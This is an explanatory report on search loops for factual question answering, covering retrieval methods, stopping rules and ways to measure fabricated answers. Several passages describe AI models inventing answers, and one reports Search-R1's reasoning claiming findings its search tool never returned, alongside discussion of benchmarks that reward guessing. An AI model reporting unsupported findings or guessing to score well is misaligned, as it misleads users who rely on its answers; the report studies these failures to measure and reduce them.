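# Search loops for factual question answering and their effect on fabricated answers

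## What a search loop is and what counts as a fabricated answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives in a plausible way. It can answer a factual question from what training stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model, or it can use a search loop. In a search loop, the model sends a query to a search tool, reads the passages that come back, and searches again if they don't settle the question. It ends with either an answer or a statement that it could not find one. Many papers call a model that works this way a search agent.

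People build search loops for several reasons, including access to recent news and sources that readers can check. A main one is the hope that a model given documents will make up fewer answers. Whether it does depends on what the loop is compared with and what counts as made up.

### Why a model makes things up from memory

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, and all were wrong. One of the titles was plausible: "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning".

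Training text contains many birthdays and dissertation titles, so a model learns very well what they look like. But nothing else in the text predicts a particular person's birthday, so the model can get it right only if that fact was in its training text, preferably more than once. When the fact is missing, the model's answer is just as fluent, because the fluency comes from the general pattern.

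Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Consider arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer that no pattern predicts, and call the share of training examples whose question turns up exactly once, with an answer, the singleton rate. For a base model (one fresh from the first stage of training, on raw text) they prove that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

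Here N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small at this stage. With a billion examples, the N term is about half a percentage point. So if 20% of birthday facts occur only once in the training text, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's estimate of unseen events, in which the number of things seen only once is a good guide to how many have not been seen at all.

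The bound does not make fabrication inevitable in a finished product. A model that always responded "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated and useless. Developers train base models further, partly to remove confident falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues blame tests for the falsehoods that remain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are therefore training it to guess. Of the ten widely used benchmarks Kalai and colleagues looked at, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

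### From memory to a loop

A search tool changes the task from recall to reading. A fact that occurred once in training, or never, may be stated on a page that the tool can fetch, and the model then only has to find it and repeat it. Search can therefore correct the birthday, if some page records it. It does not help with every kind of error. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times out of ten, which no document would have prevented. Kalai and colleagues point out that the model also still has an incentive to guess whenever a search returns no clear answer.

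This report distinguishes three set-ups. In closed-book answering, the model works from memory alone, with no tools or supplied documents. In single-shot retrieval, software fetches passages once, before the model answers, and the model cannot request more. In a search loop, the model can search again in response to what it has read, usually with different words.

To compare systems fairly, experimenters often have them all search the same snapshot, which is a fixed, stored collection of documents and its search index. For instance, *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a snapshot of 2,642 pages from the wiki for the video game *Minecraft*, stored as they stood on 31 March 2025.

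One of their questions shows the difference between the set-ups. After an opening line about flying, it reads: "What are the distinct archetypes of the Sulfur Cube entity?" The Sulfur Cube is a creature added to the game after the snapshot date, and no page in the snapshot mentions it. It has twelve archetypes, depending on the block it absorbs. The model was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

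- Closed-book, it listed three archetypes, Normal, Charged and Explosive, and added that lightning turns the first into the second. All of this was invention.
- With single-shot retrieval it got five passages, none of them about the creature, and replied that the context did not contain the answer.
- With the chance to search again, it came upon the page for the Magma Cube, an older creature, declared that "Sulfur Cube" was another name for it, and gave the Magma Cube's three sizes.

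Thakur and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how search loops normally behave. Their loop allowed at most two further rounds of retrieval, and the snapshot did not contain the answer, so more searching would not have helped. A snapshot taken after the creature's arrival would have had a page for both forms of retrieval to find. But the case shows how a loop can go wrong where a single retrieval may not. Each new search brings in more text that is nearly on topic, and eventually some of it looks good enough to use.

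### How search loops came about

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, gave the field its name, usually shortened to RAG, and its basic method, which is to fetch documents for the question and let the model combine them with the knowledge stored in its weights. The simplest form of this is single-shot retrieval. *WebGPT* (2021) gave the model a browser and used human feedback, including demonstrations of the task and comparisons between answers.

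*ReAct* (2022), by Yao and colleagues, produced similar behaviour using a prompt with a few worked examples. The model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searching, looking up a phrase or giving a final answer. The reasoning only adds to the text the model uses to choose its next action, but that is enough to let it change course after an unhelpful search.

The next step was to train models to search. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to respond in the ways that scored well. *Search-R1* (2025), by Jin and colleagues, applied this to models that issue search calls over several turns while reasoning, and reported average relative improvements of 41% and 20% over retrieval baselines for two models. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, took much the same approach without giving the model examples of reasoning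 steps to imitate.

These gains are in correct answers, and a model can get more questions right while still making up answers to the rest. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, argue that this style of training makes fabrication worse because it rewards correct answers but gives no reward for declining to answer when retrieval fails.

### Correct, wrong, abstained, or denied

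Zhang and colleagues write the final output of a search loop as y ∈ A ∪ {⊥}, where A is the set of possible answers and ⊥ stands for abstention, for example "not enough information". A response is correct if it gives an answer that matches the reference, wrong if it gives one that does not match, and an abstention if it gives no answer.

A few runs produce no final response, and experimenters have to decide how to count them. In the *Minecraft* study, 1.9% of all outputs reached their length limit before giving an answer. Thakur and colleagues excluded these from the abstention rates and scored them as zero for accuracy.

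Abstaining can be a mistake too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which creature makes a cave spider run away, it replied that the context did not contain the answer, although the top passage in that context stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos. Abstaining is right only when neither the documents nor the model's memory contains the answer.

Some responses look like abstentions but aren't. Another *Minecraft* question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4, but the item postdates the snapshot, whose pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Gemma 4 31B properly abstained, replying that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether such armor exists. Llama 3.3 70B, working closed-book, said 8 points. Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore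 provide 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor instead.

That last response is a premise denial, in which the model asserts without grounds that the thing in question does not exist. Its only basis was that some older pages did not mention the item, which is weak evidence because things may have changed since those pages were written. Thakur and colleagues count a premise denial as a failure even if the claim is true, because they judge whether the model had enough evidence to justify it. On their unanswerable questions, premise denials made up 32.4% of responses without retrieval, 13.8% with single-shot retrieval and 17.5% with the loop.

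Rejecting a premise is often right. The grading rules in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), for example, accept "Leopards don't have wings" as a good response to "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a test question about where a woman is buried, but according to the supplied text she is alive and lives in London. In both cases the model has solid grounds for the correction, from common knowledge or from the supplied text, whereas it had none in the copper armor example.

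Counting premise denials as abstentions can change results. When Thakur and colleagues rescored their data under this more lenient rule, their findings about retrieval still held, but those about newer models and about step-by-step "thinking" before the answer changed. The two kinds of response are also hard to tell apart in practice. The team's automatic grader matched the majority of human annotators on 96% of 70 responses, and the disagreements mostly concerned responses that open with "the context does not contain the answer" and then deny that the thing exists.

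### Fabricated, copied or misread

A fabricated answer is a specific answer, stated as fact, without adequate support from evidence or reliable memory. Most papers use the word "hallucination", but not always with the same meaning. Kalai and colleagues use it for any plausible falsehood, including errors a model learned from bad training text. Thakur and colleagues prefer "confabulation", meaning plausible details invented to fill a gap in knowledge.

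Two other kinds of error can look the same as fabrication to someone who sees only the answer. In the cave spider example, if a vandal had edited the wiki page to name the wrong animal, a model that repeated it would be copying an error from a bad source. If the page were right and the model picked another animal mentioned there, it would be misreading a good source. The answer would be a fabrication only if no source available to the model covered the question and it named an animal anyway. Copied errors call for a cleaner document collection, misreadings for a better reader, and fabrications for a model that declines to answer when its sources don't cover the question.

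Most experiments don't distinguish between the three. They count a final answer as wrong if it doesn't match the reference and isn't an abstention. Wrong answers are therefore a proxy for fabricated ones, and how good a proxy they are depends on the experiment.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, ran search agents on a snapshot of 21 million Wikipedia passages after deleting the passages that supported the answers, so there was no good source left to misread. Of the wrong answers, 65% repeated text from an irrelevant passage that the tool had returned. These answers count as fabrications because the text they repeat doesn't support them, much as in the Magma Cube example. Search-R1 also produced a cruder kind of fabrication. When the search tool returned only a message that it had found nothing reliable, the model still gave wrong answers, and in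 72% of those wrong runs its written reasoning reported a finding that the tool had not returned.

The count can be too low because a lucky guess is scored as correct even though it has no support. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on questions about the new *Minecraft* pages, all of which were created after its training data ended. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to guesses based on the game's older rules. The count can also be too high, since automatic string comparison can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, so Chandradevan and colleagues treat their rates of wrong answers as upper bounds. They maintain that differences between conditions are unaffected. That seems reasonable if the systems phrase their answers in similar ways, but less safe if one tends to quote documents and the other to paraphrase from memory.

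## The loop step by step

The program that runs a search loop is short. In outline:

```
context   = question
calls     = 0
searching = needs_search(context)

while searching and calls < limit:
    query     = write_query(context)
    results   = search_tool(query)
    context   = context + query + read(results)
    calls     = calls + 1
    searching = something_missing(context)

return an answer based on context, or "not found"
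```

The search tool and the counter are ordinary software. The language model does everything else, usually without a separate component for each job. It continues the context so far with text that contains either another query or a final response.

Many loops use the ReAct format, in which reasoning alternates with actions. Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GrepSeek*, write a run on a question q as a sequence of triples, τ = {(tᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ)}, with at most T steps. Here tᵢ is a piece of written reasoning, aᵢ is an action (a search or a final answer) and oᵢ is the observation, meaning whatever the tool returned. At step i the model π produces the reasoning and the action together, given the question and everything before that step:

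(tᵢ, aᵢ) ~ π(· | q, τ₍<ᵢ₎)

The software runs the action and appends the observation to the text. Markers separate reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final answer, but all four are part of the same text, which the model rereads at the next step. If the reasoning at step 2 states a guess as a finding, the model rereads that guess at step 3 along with the retrieved passages.

A search loop can do worse than a single retrieval, so the choices made at each step matter. Salemi and colleagues compared several methods on one 9-billion-parameter model and eight sets of questions, mostly scoring answers by their word overlap with the reference. Closed-book answering averaged 0.25 and single-shot retrieval 0.39. IRCoT, an untrained loop that alternates reasoning with retrieval, averaged 0.32 with the same retriever, while the trained Search-R1 loop averaged 0.49.

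### Whether to search at all

The simplest policy is to search every time. This costs money, takes time, and fills the context with text the model may not need. The alternative is to search only when the model is unsure, which requires some way to detect that it is unsure.

Two methods from 2023 produce such a sign while the model writes its answer. In *FLARE*, by Jiang and colleagues, the model drafts its next sentence. If it gave any word in the draft a low probability, the software turns the draft into a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence using the results. *Self-RAG*, by Asai and colleagues, trains the model to include special marks in its output. One mark triggers a retrieval, and others record the model's judgment of whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports what the model has just written.

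Commercial models now mostly make the choice themselves. The developer offers a search tool, the model calls it or doesn't, and outsiders see only the outcome. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, measured how well this works, and a revised version from August 2026 covers four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kale used two sets of questions:

- The static set has 783 questions about dated facts from before the models' training cut-offs, such as who ran an organisation in 2016. A model could in principle answer all of them from memory.
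- The dynamic set has 288 questions in the present tense, such as who runs it now. Kale kept only those whose answers changed after the cut-offs, so memory gives the wrong answer.

Each model could search up to twice per question, and nothing in the prompt encouraged it to search. Kale also ran every question in the static set with search switched off.

| Model | Static, no search | Static, search available | Dynamic, search available | Share of dynamic questions searched |
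|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 93.9% |

Access to search raised every model's accuracy on the static set, with the largest gains for the two small models. Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the 783 static questions. Its answer went from wrong to right in 295 of those cases and from right to wrong in 33; 210 answers stayed right and 143 stayed wrong. The main risk was therefore that a search would leave a wrong answer uncorrected, since searching rarely spoiled a right one.

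Some models were more accurate than others when they skipped the search. GPT-5-mini skipped it on 176 static questions and got 94% of them right, while Haiku 4.5 skipped it on 102 and got 79% right. On the dynamic set, every answer given without a search was wrong. Nothing in a model's weights marks a fact as out of date, so the only warning is wording in the question such as "current".

Accuracy also fell as the number of searches rose. Haiku 4.5 got 78% of static questions right after one search and 35% after two. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can do harm. It seems more likely that the model mostly searches again when the first search has failed, so the two-search group contains the harder questions.

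The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 1. Kale compared this confidence with their accuracy using the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. With search available, the error rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku 4.5, 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.08 to 0.21 for Sonnet 4.6.

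Kale concludes that search makes the models systematically overconfident, but the reported results don't fully support this. Sonnet 4.6 was right 86.8% of the time with search on. Even if it had claimed complete certainty on every question, it would have overstated its accuracy by only 13.2 points, and the reported gap is 21 points. Some of the gap must come from correct answers with low stated confidence, unless Kale computed it on a different subset of questions. The safer conclusion is that stated confidence became a poorer guide to correctness, which is still a problem for a loop that uses it to decide when to search again.

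Kale marked each response only as correct or incorrect, so the study can't show how many of the remaining errors were fabrications. It does give some support for searching by default. Kale also sent every dynamic question to Google and gave the same models a summary of the top two results, with no search tool of their own. The models then got between 85% and 91% right, a gain of 19 to 25 points. With their built-in tools, they had skipped the search on at most 12.5% of these questions, so better queries or a better search engine must explain part of the gain. Kale warns that this compares two whole systems and doesn't isolate search quality. Each call to the built-in tools cost one cent, so price is rarely a reason to skip the search for a factual question.

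### Writing the query

Two annotators reviewed samples of the wrong answers that followed a search. On the static set, they attributed 50% to 60% of these errors to the query, depending on the model. Poor or outdated sources were the second most common cause, and failures to use good evidence were the least common. When asked for the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016, for example, one model searched for "OKF CEO", which dropped the year and shortened the name, and it answered with a later chief executive.

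Here the user's own words would have made a better query. For a question about one fact, they usually contain everything the search needs, so rewriting them can only lose information.

They work less well when the question has several parts, because no single page may match all of them. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (Zhuang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a question that didn't name its subject. The model wrote fifteen queries over five search calls, each aimed at a different group of clues, and checked the candidates only afterwards. Splitting such a question into sub-questions is almost unavoidable. A reasonable rule is to keep every name and date that the sub-question depends on. Including the model's own guess at the answer is riskier, because the query then tends to return pages about the guess.

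### Finding and reading the text

The usual keyword method is BM25. It gives each document d a score for a query q:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w,d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(w,d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d|/L) )

The sum runs over the words w in the query. IDF(w) is larger for rarer words, f(w,d) counts how often the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length and L is the average document length. The setting k₁ controls how much repeated occurrences add to the score, and b controls how heavily the formula penalises long documents. Zhuang and colleagues used k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, which are common defaults.

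Embedding search uses a second model to turn every passage into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the query and returns the passages with the nearest vectors. This finds paraphrases that share no words with the query, which BM25 can't do, but it needs more memory and computing time. For a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, Salemi and colleagues needed 221 GB of memory and 62 hours on a high-end graphics processor to index the text with a large embedding model.

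Whether an embedding model or BM25 works better depends on the questions. Salemi and colleagues trained the Search-R1 loop with different retrievers on the same base model. On PopQA, a set of single-fact questions, the loop scored 0.51 with a large embedding model and 0.42 with BM25. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 hard questions, each with several indirect clues, and its own fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. There, the loop answered 19% of questions correctly with the embedding model and 27% with BM25.

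One reason may be that search agents tend to write short strings of keywords, as people do in a web search box. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that such queries favour BM25, and that neural rankers do worse partly because they were trained on different kinds of queries. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) attributes the low published scores of BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus mainly to badly chosen parameters and short result lists. With those fixed, BM25 matched or beat the published embedding baselines.

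A hybrid runs both keyword and embedding search and merges the two ranked lists. A common way to merge them is reciprocal rank fusion, which adds up 1/(c + rank) for each document across the lists, where c is a constant. This uses only ranks, so the two methods' scores don't need to be comparable. Since keyword and embedding search often find different relevant documents, a hybrid is a sensible default when the extra computation is acceptable. A reranker, a slower model that reorders the top results, can follow any of these methods. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, reranking improved answers and reduced the number of searches.

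The loop also determines how much of each result the agent reads. Short passages leave room in the context for more searches, and in the same experiments they gave better answers than whole documents when the agent had no separate tool for opening a page. But a passage can end just before the needed fact. Zhuang and colleagues ran an agent that got 512-token snippets from BM25 (a token is a word or part of one) and could open any document in full. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent's searches found 77.5% of the documents that held the evidence, about as many as a better-performing system found, but it opened only about two documents per question and answered 68% of the questions correctly. In the Pi-Serini experiments, too, the right document was often among the results, but the agent didn't always open or use it.

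A compromise is to save whole pages as files and let the model search within them. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that adding this to an agent with search and a browser improved its results and lowered its cost on tasks that needed specific facts from many sites.

### Searching the files directly

Some systems in 2026 dropped the index altogether. In direct corpus search, the model gets a command line and the raw files. It uses `grep`, a command that prints every line containing a given string, along with commands for listing files and reading parts of them. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a copy of Wikipedia with one document per line. The first command searches for lines that mention Spider-Man and look like titles, and finds a document called "Spider-Man in film". The second searches for that exact title and prints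 the passage, including the screenwriters' names.

Li and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. It got 69% right with an embedding retriever and 80% with direct search, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. With direct search, it correctly answered 176 questions that it had missed with the retriever, and it missed 76 that it had answered correctly with the retriever. In 142 of the 176, the retriever had found at least one evidence document, and in 59 it had found all of them. So the gain came mostly from what the model could do after reaching a document, such as looking for an exact phrase and reading the lines around it.

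The agents being compared also ran in different software. The direct-search agent ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which has its own prompts and way of handling long contexts. A second test, with GPT-5.4 nano, used a much simpler program. On 100 questions, the agent scored 61% with only `grep` and a file reader and 45% with the embedding retriever, using about the same number of tool calls. With a full command line, it scored 73%.

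Zhuang and colleagues then compared direct search with a BM25 agent on three models and found a less consistent advantage. They also tested a hybrid, in which BM25 copies up to 1,000 documents per query into a folder and the model uses the command line only inside that folder. The table gives their results on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions as right / no response / wrong, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

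| Model | BM25 snippets | Direct search of all files | Direct search of a retrieved folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 73 / 1 / 26 | 60 / 18 / 22 | 78 / 2 / 20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68 / 12 / 20 | 78 / 5 / 17 | 78 / 1 / 21 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 65 / 0 / 35 | 71 / 7 / 22 | 68 / 0 / 32 |

With MiMo, a model from Xiaomi, direct search of all files lost badly because 18 runs hit the time limit, even though it was allowed three times as many model calls and 50% more time than the other systems. With GPT-5.4 mini, it tied with the hybrid at four times the cost. The BM25 baseline was also much stronger in this test, where GPT-5.4 nano with BM25 scored 65%, compared with 32% in Li and colleagues' test. The question samples may differ, but a gap that large suggests part of direct search's original advantage came from a weak baseline.

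With every model, direct search of all files produced fewer wrong answers than BM25 snippets. This doesn't necessarily mean the models fabricated less, because the missing responses are mostly runs that timed out rather than abstentions. The effect was much stronger at a million documents, where GPT-5.4 nano got 60 right, ran out of time on 33, and so gave at most 7 wrong answers.

That slowdown is the method's main weakness. Each broad `grep` scans the whole collection and, as *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) points out, may treat every file as equally promising. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9 and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. Several later systems, including the hybrid above and the one in *Dr-DCI* (2026), therefore use a retriever to limit the search. The hybrid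 held its accuracy at a million documents.

Salemi and colleagues sped up search differently. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write precise commands and built an index, which the model never sees, of which documents contain which words, so that each command scans only documents that could match. On 21 million passages, this cut the average search from 5.39 seconds to 0.07 without changing its output. Their agent averaged 0.52 across the eight question sets, against 0.49 for the best retriever-based loop, with its clearest gains on questions that need several documents. It did worse on PopQA. Exact matching fails when a name has an accent in the text but not in the query, and `grep` returns matches in file order, so a passing mention can come before the main article.

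Results are similarly mixed for long chat histories. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared `grep` with embedding search on 116 questions about such histories. When results went straight into the context, `grep` did better with every combination of model and program, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When results went into a file that the model had to open, embedding search did better in five of ten combinations, and GPT-5.4 with `grep` dropped from 93.1% to 55.2%. In one of the programs, the agent began every `grep` run with fifteen results from embedding search, so those runs didn't test `grep` alone.

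Direct search is a strong option for a modest-sized collection when the questions contain exact names. For a large collection, the evidence better supports retrieving first and then using text-search commands on the results. These experiments measured accuracy, not whether direct search makes a model more likely to report that the answer isn't there.

### What accumulates in the context

Suppose each search returns five passages of 100 words, a common size for Wikipedia collections. Eight searches add about 4,000 words. If the question needs two of those passages, only 200 of those words are useful. The model receives the whole context at every step, so over eight steps it processes 500 + 1,000 + … + 4,000 = 18,000 words of passages.

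Hard questions produce much more retrieved text. With GPT-5.4 mini, the BM25 agent of Zhuang and colleagues made 37 searches per question. Each search returned five snippets of 512 tokens, for a total of about 95,000 tokens per question. Some of the agent's 12 missing responses came from runs that filled the context window.

The search tool chose the irrelevant passages because they resembled the question, so some of them can be mistaken for an answer, as the Magma Cube page was. In some experiments, extra search turns also make a model less likely to abstain.

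Software can trim the context as the loop runs. Li and colleagues tested several levels of trimming with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions. Accuracy was 72% without trimming and 69% when each tool result was cut to 20,000 characters. Adding a rule that replaced old results with short placeholders once results passed 240,000 characters in total gave 77%, and adding model-written summaries to that gave 73%. Li and colleagues judged the third setting best, but with 100 questions, chance could account for much of a difference of five or eight points. Trimming also carries a risk of fabrication, because once a passage is gone, the model has only its own notes on it and can't check them unless it searches again.

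### When to stop

A fixed limit on calls keeps the cost predictable and ends runs that are making no progress. But no single limit suits every question, and one that is too low stops the loop before it reaches the second page when an answer needs two. If the model instead decides when it has enough information, the number of calls can vary with the question's difficulty, but a poor decision can end the loop too early or too late.

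Most loops use both. Salemi and colleagues limited their agent to six turns on ordinary questions. It averaged 2.3 to 2.7 commands for single-fact questions and 2.8 to 3.8 for those needing several documents, so it usually stopped well before the limit. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the limit was sixteen, it averaged 6.9.

How a program handles the limit affects fabrication more than where the limit is set. Some programs require a final answer at that point, which amounts to asking for a guess. Zhuang and colleagues switched this off and recorded runs that reached the limit as having no answer. With the retrieved-folder system, the full GPT-5.4 model got 82 questions right and 10 wrong, and reached the limit on the other 8. GPT-5.4 mini got 78 right and 21 wrong. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model continuing to search when it might have committed to a weak guess.

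Their prompt, however, told the model to repeat the search until it was confident and then give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. It included no format for reporting that the collection didn't contain the answer, so a model that followed the instructions could only answer or keep searching.

### One question, with and without the page

HotpotQA is a public set of questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages. One question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The two runs below are illustrations and don't come from a log.

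When both pages are in the snapshot, the loop goes like this:

1. The question names a character and a film but not the actress, so the model searches for "Kiss and Tell film Corliss Archer actress".
2. One of the five results, from the page on the 1945 film, says that Shirley Temple played the part. The others are about a sequel and about radio and television series with the same character.
3. The government position is still missing, so the model searches for "Shirley Temple government position".
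4. Her page says that she was US ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia, and also Chief of Protocol of the United States.
5. Nothing is missing now. The model stops and answers "Chief of Protocol", which matches the reference. (Either ambassadorship would have the same support, but a simple comparison with the reference would mark it wrong.)

If Temple's page and any other passage that mentions her government posts were deleted, the first three steps would go as before. The second search would then return pages on her films and, because the query contains "Shirley" and "government", perhaps one on Shirley Williams, a British politician who was education secretary in the 1970s.

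A fabricated answer can enter at several points from here, starting with the model's judgement of what is missing. If the model takes the passage on Williams to be about the actress, it stops and answers "Secretary of State for Education", with a real page as its apparent source. If it correctly rejects the passage, it may put a guess into its next query, such as "Shirley Temple ambassador to the United Nations". The results will include more pages about Temple and about the United Nations, and the guess is now in the context, where the model can later treat it as already known.

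The last point is the response itself. Temple is famous, so a model may well recall her diplomatic career, and an answer from reliable memory isn't a fabrication. But if the model recalls only that she was a diplomat and makes up a specific post, the answer is fabricated. Both answers would look equally confident, and the retrieved text would support neither. An invented post is more likely if the program requires an answer at the call limit.

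If the film's page is missing instead, the error can start earlier. The results would still include the radio series, in which Janet Waldo played Corliss Archer. A model that mistakes her for the film actress will use its second search to look up the wrong person's career, and any government position it then reports will be made up. If either page is missing and the model can't reliably fill the gap from memory, it should say which link it couldn't establish.

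## Measuring whether search reduces fabrication

A single run, like the one about Shirley Temple, can show how a search loop goes wrong, but not whether the loop makes fabrication more or less common. To measure that, an experimenter needs to have one model answer the same several hundred questions under three conditions: closed-book, with single-shot retrieval and with a search loop. Everything else should stay the same, including the model's version and settings, the snapshot and the grading.

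### Three arms and two kinds of question

Comparing closed-book answering with single-shot retrieval measures the effect of adding documents, and comparing single-shot retrieval with the search loop measures the effect of further searching. Researchers who leave out single-shot retrieval will attribute to the loop any improvement that one retrieval would have achieved.

The second step is harder to interpret, because a loop does more than search again. In the *Minecraft* study, Thakur and colleagues' loop added new queries, more passages and an extra prompt for the model to judge whether the passages were sufficient. To isolate the effect of the amount of text, they gave 11 models a single retrieval of ten passages instead of five. Without a comparison like this, an experiment can show that a loop changes the number of wrong answers but not why.

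Some, but not all, of the questions should be unanswerable. When search can find nearly every answer, a model that never abstains will look excellent because it has few chances to fabricate. A model that always abstains will look perfect if every question is unanswerable. Thakur and colleagues used 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

The answerable and unanswerable questions also have to look alike, or the model could use superficial differences to decide when to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* matches them by meaning and length. For example, it pairs "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state, with a version that specifies the country. Thakur and colleagues dropped questions containing words like "new" or "recently", then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart. On a scale where 0.5 is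 chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.57 using phrasing alone and 0.80 when the names of game items were included.

Chandradevan and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each question twice, once on the intact snapshot and once after deleting the passages that support the answer. The wording is identical both times in this removed-evidence test, so any difference in the answers must come from the documents.

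### What the prompt can do by itself

Suppose the closed-book prompt is "Answer the question" and the retrieval prompt is "Answer from these passages, or say that you don't know". If the retrieval arm produces fewer wrong answers, we can't tell from this experiment whether the passages or the permission to abstain caused the drop.

Prompt wording alone can greatly change how often a model abstains. Thakur and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on the same questions and retrieval with two prompt templates. It correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions with one template and 75.7% with the other. Wording affects large models too. When Chandradevan and colleagues added an instruction to answer "unknown" if there was no supporting evidence, Claude Opus 5.5's abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 21.4% on one set of questions whose evidence had been removed.

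Telling a model to use only the supplied documents can make it decline answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tried this prompt on six open-weight models in nine configurations, with one retrieved passage per question. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt let them use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. The restrictive prompt turns the task into checking whether a passage contains the answer, which has no closed-book equivalent.

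Every arm therefore needs the same permission to abstain, in words that make sense with or without documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses one suitable wording. Its prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident, and states that abstaining is better than being wrong. In the loop, the model must also be allowed to abstain when it reaches its call limit.

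The same prompt may affect the model differently when its context includes five passages. A careful experimenter would run all three arms under two prompts, one that invites abstention and one that doesn't mention it, and check whether the effect of search appears under both.

### Three ways to count wrong answers

Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions, so that the total is N = C + W + A. Premise denials count in W here. Published "hallucination rates" divide W by different things:

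- **W/N** is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. Chandradevan and colleagues report this rate. So did the original SimpleQA benchmark, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced at OpenAI.
- **W/(C+W)** is the share of the answers given that are wrong. SimpleQA reports the complement, C/(C+W), as "correct given attempted", and Zhang and colleagues call it precision.
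- **W/(W+A)** is the share of failures in which the model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. AA-Omniscience uses this one.

The AA-Omniscience formula is i/(p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct answers, and a the number of abstentions. This is W/(W+A) with partly correct answers added to the denominator. For example, an answer of "25" would be partly correct if the reference is 24.8.

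An invented example with 1,000 answerable questions shows how much the choice matters.

| | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 400 | 800 |
| Wrong (W) | 300 | 120 |
| Abstained (A) | 300 | 80 |
| W/N | 30% | 12% |
| W/(C+W) | 42.9% | 13.0% |
| W/(W+A) | 50% | 60% |
| Accuracy, C/N | 40% | 80% |
| Precision, C/(C+W) | 57.1% | 87.0% |
| Harmonic mean of accuracy and precision | 47.1% | 83.3% |

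With search, the model gives far fewer wrong answers, and its answers are much more reliable. But when it fails to find the right answer, it is more likely to guess than to abstain. Someone who reports only the rate of wrong answers will therefore say that search reduces hallucination, while someone who reports only how often the model guesses when it fails to find the right answer will say that search increases it.

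The third rate can be misleading because the two arms fail on different questions. Search could have corrected 180 of the wrong answers and 220 of the abstentions, and left the other 200 responses unchanged. The rate would still rise from 50% to 60%, although no abstention had become a guess. To find out whether search makes the model guess, the experimenter has to compare each question across the arms and count how many abstentions became wrong answers and how many wrong answers became abstentions.

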